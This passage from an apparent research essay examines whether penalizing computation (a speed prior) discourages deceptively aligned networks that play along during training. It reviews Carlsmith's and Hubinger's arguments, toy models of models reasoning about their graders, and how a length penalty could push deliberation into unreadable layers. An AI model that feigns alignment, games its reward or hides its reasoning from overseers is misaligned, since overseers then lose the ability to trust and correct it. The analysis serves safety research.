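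Carlsmith then makes a rough estimate for a network with 1,000 layers that can do at most 10,000 steps in a row per input. If deciding to play along takes ten of those steps, and no work on the task happens until the decision is finished, deception uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He guesses that storing a concept like honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. The share of computation is a thousand times the share of parameters, and he concludes that the loss of speed probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

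The comparison treats a percentage of computation as equivalent to the same percentage of parameters, and nobody has shown that the two are equivalent. Both effects are also tiny. If halving a network's serial computation raised its loss by 4%, losing 0.1% of that computation would raise the loss by about 0.006%. Carlsmith himself says that both effects could be lost in noise from things like the choice of when to stop training. If the ten steps can run in parallel with work on the task, they may take no serial computation away from it.

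He also considers whether a network with a direct interest in its task would do it better, as someone who loves stacking bricks may stack them better than someone who does it for the money. He gives this argument little weight, but it doesn't depend on running time, so it would still apply if deceptive reasoning took no extra time.

### Remembering the conclusion

A network with memory may have to do the extra reasoning only once. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, which Hubinger posted in March 2022, points out that such a network can store its conclusion about what training rewards, after which the speed penalty applies only to looking it up. The anonymous post also says that memory lasting from one episode to the next could remove the penalty altogether, and recommends that developers avoid such memory. A commenter suggested penalizing thinking time per chess move or per predicted word instead,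 which would also work in a single long episode. But a lookup takes little time, so the penalty for it would be small under that rule too.

A better reply, from Carlsmith, is that a stored conclusion takes up parameters, much as a stored goal does, so the deceptive network loses some of its simplicity advantage. Once the instruction "do well in training" produces good behavior by itself, training might also keep the instruction and discard the goal that led to it.

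### When the fastest solution is a search

A different objection applies to networks that search for a method while they run. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argued that even the smallest circuit for a task might be deceptive, because a penalty on the circuit doesn't carry over to the method the circuit finds.

Suppose a circuit must perform many tasks, each of which is to label an image given some labeled examples. The circuit could store a ready-made method for every task, but it would grow with each one, whereas a learning algorithm stays the same size. If each stored method takes 2,000 gates and a learning algorithm takes a million, the learning algorithm takes fewer gates for any collection of more than 500 tasks. The smallest circuit then trains a model on the examples and runs it. A fast search settles on models that are easy to find, which tend to be simple but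 needn't be fast. If the simplest model for some task is deceptive, the circuit may find and run it.

The formal proof combines the collection into a single task, in which the environment picks one of the original tasks at random and stays in it. Good average performance on the combined task is the same as good average performance on the collection, so the same circuit is the smallest for both.

A commenter noticed that this proof uses neither the assumption about search nor any property of deception. It shows only that a question about collections of tasks is equivalent to one about single tasks. The argument therefore depends on the informal premise that searching is the way to solve some natural collection of tasks with the least computation, and that the search sometimes finds a deceptive model.

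Another commenter doubted that search would be the most efficient method. The commenter argued that people use machine learning because they can't write the fast program directly, but the smallest circuit is the best one that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. That circuit might identify the type of task and apply excellent heuristics. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the minimum of any convex (bowl-shaped) function, where it is hard to see what would beat gradient descent. The commenter agreed that a lookup table wouldn't work on infinitely many inputs, but still expected direct heuristics to beat learning. Hubinger's example shows that search can be the efficient choice, but it supports only half of the premise, because the search returns the lowest point of a curve, which has no goals.

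### Varied training and general strategies

*Physics of RL* (2026) gives some support to the idea that varied tasks favor general strategies. In its toy model of reinforcement learning, a network can approach each task either by reasoning about how the grader will score its output or by using a habit specific to that environment. Each approach improves with use, and the improvement partly carries over to similar environments.

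If reasoning about reward works better on average than the local habits and carries over at least as well, adding environments lets it take over from a rarer start. In the simulations, the boundary between taking over and failing to is close to a straight line on a log-log plot of initial frequency against number of environments. A tenfold drop in initial frequency can therefore be offset by multiplying the number of environments by a roughly fixed factor.

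The post treats reasoning about reward as necessary for deceptive alignment, but such reasoning can also be harmless. Its toy model assumes that improvement in one approach doesn't help the other, which the post considers unrealistic. The model explicitly leaves out speed penalties, such as a penalty on the length of written reasoning, and one commenter asked for a cost term. The model therefore supports the claim about variety but doesn't test whether a speed penalty could offset the effect of variety.

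*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to think about that question using the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In one experiment, a small policy chose from a finite table of actions, and the reward depended only on each action's quality. A second trait, which was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward, became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. When none of the available actions had the trait, its frequency did not change.

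By the same logic, a speed penalty reduces deceptive reasoning only if it makes the overall correlation between that reasoning and reward negative. If reasoning about the grader raises the average score by two points out of 100, and the penalty for the extra length subtracts a tenth of a point, the reasoning still becomes more common during training.

### What a stronger penalty costs

A developer could increase the speed penalty, but Hubinger expects the resulting networks to generalize badly. His evidence is double descent, in which test error first falls as networks grow, then rises to a peak around the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then falls again. In a translation experiment he cites, the smallest networks that fitted the data had the worst test loss on the graph. He concludes that real data follow a simplicity prior and that competition will push developers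 away from a speed prior.

His earlier post, *Musings on the Speed Prior*, gives another example. Suppose a network learns the physics of spheres bouncing in a box, and in training the spheres collide only with their neighbors. The fastest rule ignores all other pairs, so it fails as soon as the spheres mix, while a simple rule would cover any two spheres. But the post also argues that training data with more mixing would teach even a speed-biased network the general rule. Human brains have plenty of memory but do serial computation slowly, so a strong preference for speed is evidently compatible with solving complex tasks.

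The evidence from double descent is also weaker than it looks, because the translation experiment varied the width of the network's internal representation. A wider network does more operations in parallel but not more in sequence. According to *Musings on the Speed Prior*, networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so a developer could penalize depth with little loss of performance. Depth is also more relevant than width if deceptive reasoning consists of steps that depend on one another.

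A limit on depth still leaves room for other reasoning on easy inputs, because an ordinary network uses all its layers on every input and an easy one doesn't need many of them. A penalty on average computation would discourage this extra reasoning. Hubinger thinks such a penalty might make a network honest on easy inputs, but that deception might remain the easiest approach on hard ones.

Such a penalty requires a network that can stop early. A commenter on the anonymous post described a design that runs the same layers repeatedly, learns a probability of stopping after each pass, and averages the outputs, weighted by those probabilities. The poster worried that later passes could scale up their outputs to compensate for a low weight. The commenter wasn't sure this would be easy, because all passes share the same parameters.

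### Reasoning that a network does not write down

A language model can reason in the text it writes or within its layers before it writes the next word. The limit on depth applies only to reasoning within the layers. Xu and colleagues' experiment showed that even a shallow network can do long serial computations if it writes out each step.

The layers alone allow far fewer dependent steps, but perhaps enough for deception. Merrill and Sabharwal's result for regular languages suggests that a network of ordinary depth can track about a hundred simple dependent steps. By that measure, the ten steps in Carlsmith's estimate would fit easily. But recognizing a regular language is much simpler than planning, and one step in a plan may take many layers, so the result is weak evidence about deception.

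*Physics of RL* reports that reasoning about reward has already emerged without anyone intending it. Such reasoning is easiest to see when the model writes it down. A penalty on the length of written text might discourage it, but could also push a short deliberation into the model's layers, where the penalty doesn't apply and people can't read it. A developer who wants to discourage deception by favoring speed would therefore have to limit reasoning both in the text and in the layers.

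### From fast programs to a fast network

All these arguments require a penalty on the network's own computation, but the step limit applies to the programs that generate the training data. Whether the limit leads to a penalty on the network's computation depends on how the developer chooses and trains the network.

Suppose the developer fixes the network's depth in advance. By Carlsmith's figures, each layer can perform up to ten serial steps, so the six-layer Transformer in the 2024 experiments could perform at most 60. Ten steps of deceptive reasoning would use a sixth of them, which is a serious burden if the task needs the rest. This burden comes from the architecture, so it would be the same even if the programs that generated the training data had run for a million steps.

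The step limit could matter if the developer chooses the network's depth to suit the data. The anonymous post recommends starting with little computation and adding more only until performance is good enough. Suppose six layers are enough to predict the output of 1,000-step programs, while million-step programs need 24. The lower step limit then leads to a tighter limit on the network's computation, and ten extra steps take up 17% of what is available instead of 4%.

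This works only if the output of slower programs is always harder to predict, and the counting loop and pseudorandom generators are counterexamples. A developer who kept adding layers until the network predicted pseudorandom output well would be adding them indefinitely.

A network that can stop early is a similar case. If its training penalizes every pass, it learns to stop sooner on easy data, so extra reasoning takes up a larger share of its computation. The penalty, rather than the step limit on the programs, still discourages deception, because without the penalty a lower limit wouldn't make the network stop sooner.

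The effect reverses when a network has more capacity than the data require. Suppose a 100-layer network can do 1,000 steps in a row and prediction requires 60. The other 940 are unused, so the network could use ten of them for deceptive reasoning without taking any from prediction. If a lower step limit makes the data easier, so that prediction requires only 30 steps, 970 are unused. Such spare capacity may be common, because a developer who plans to train on text later will choose a network large enough for text.

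| Network | Steps available | Steps needed for the data | Effect of ten extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth fixed at six layers | 60 | 60 | Takes a sixth of the computation from the task, whatever the step limit |
| Depth chosen for 1,000-step programs | 60 | 60 | Takes a sixth of the computation from the task |
| Depth chosen for million-step programs | 240 | 240 | Takes 4% of the computation from the task |
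| 100 layers, 1,000-step programs | 1,000 | 60 | None |

The step limit might also help with a problem that a penalty on the network can't solve, which is how to make a fast circuit search only among fast models. Hubinger leaves this problem open. Program sampling provides the kind of varied tasks that *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* describes, since each sequence comes from a new program and the network has to infer the rule from the output. There are far too many programs for the network to store a method for each. A network that had fully learned the step-limited prior would give no weight to rules that take more than s steps, so its internal search would also be restricted by speed. This would restrict only the rules the network considers, and the network could still have a goal of its own. The argument also assumes that the network inherits the cutoff, which no experiment has tested.

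### Programs with nothing to deceive

Deceptive alignment is hardly possible for a network trained only on BrainPhoque data. In Hubinger's account, a network becomes deceptive only after it understands its training process well and has a long-term goal. The BrainPhoque data contain no overseer or deployment, and a theory about its trainers wouldn't help a network predict the next symbol.

This protection comes mostly from the content of the data, not the speed of the programs. If the limit were raised from 1,000 steps to a million, the programs would still produce no descriptions of machine learning companies. A network trained on slower but equally uninformative programs would be just as safe in this respect.

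The situation changes when developers continue training on natural data, as Bloem and Gu and colleagues did on a small scale. Text can teach a network what training is, who oversees it and what happens after deployment. The step limit doesn't apply to text, which people may have thought about for years before writing. The earlier training then affects the result only through the weights from which the new training starts.

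Hubinger distinguishes between low and high path dependence in training. If path dependence is low, different starting weights lead to much the same final network, so the step limit on the earlier data has little lasting effect. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards thinking it was low. If path dependence is high, the starting weights could influence the result, but the direction is unclear. A network might keep a tendency to use rules that take little computation. It might also start with a strong general ability to infer rules, and so understand its training process before it has learned what people want. Hubinger argues that this order makes deception more likely.

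An experiment could compare these possibilities by training identical networks on programs with different step limits, then training all of them on the same text. If the networks can stop early, the computation each one uses on the text can be measured. If those trained with a lower step limit used less computation at equal accuracy, the limit would have had a lasting effect on the networks' own computation. If there were no difference, the speed argument would have to rely on a penalty during the later training.
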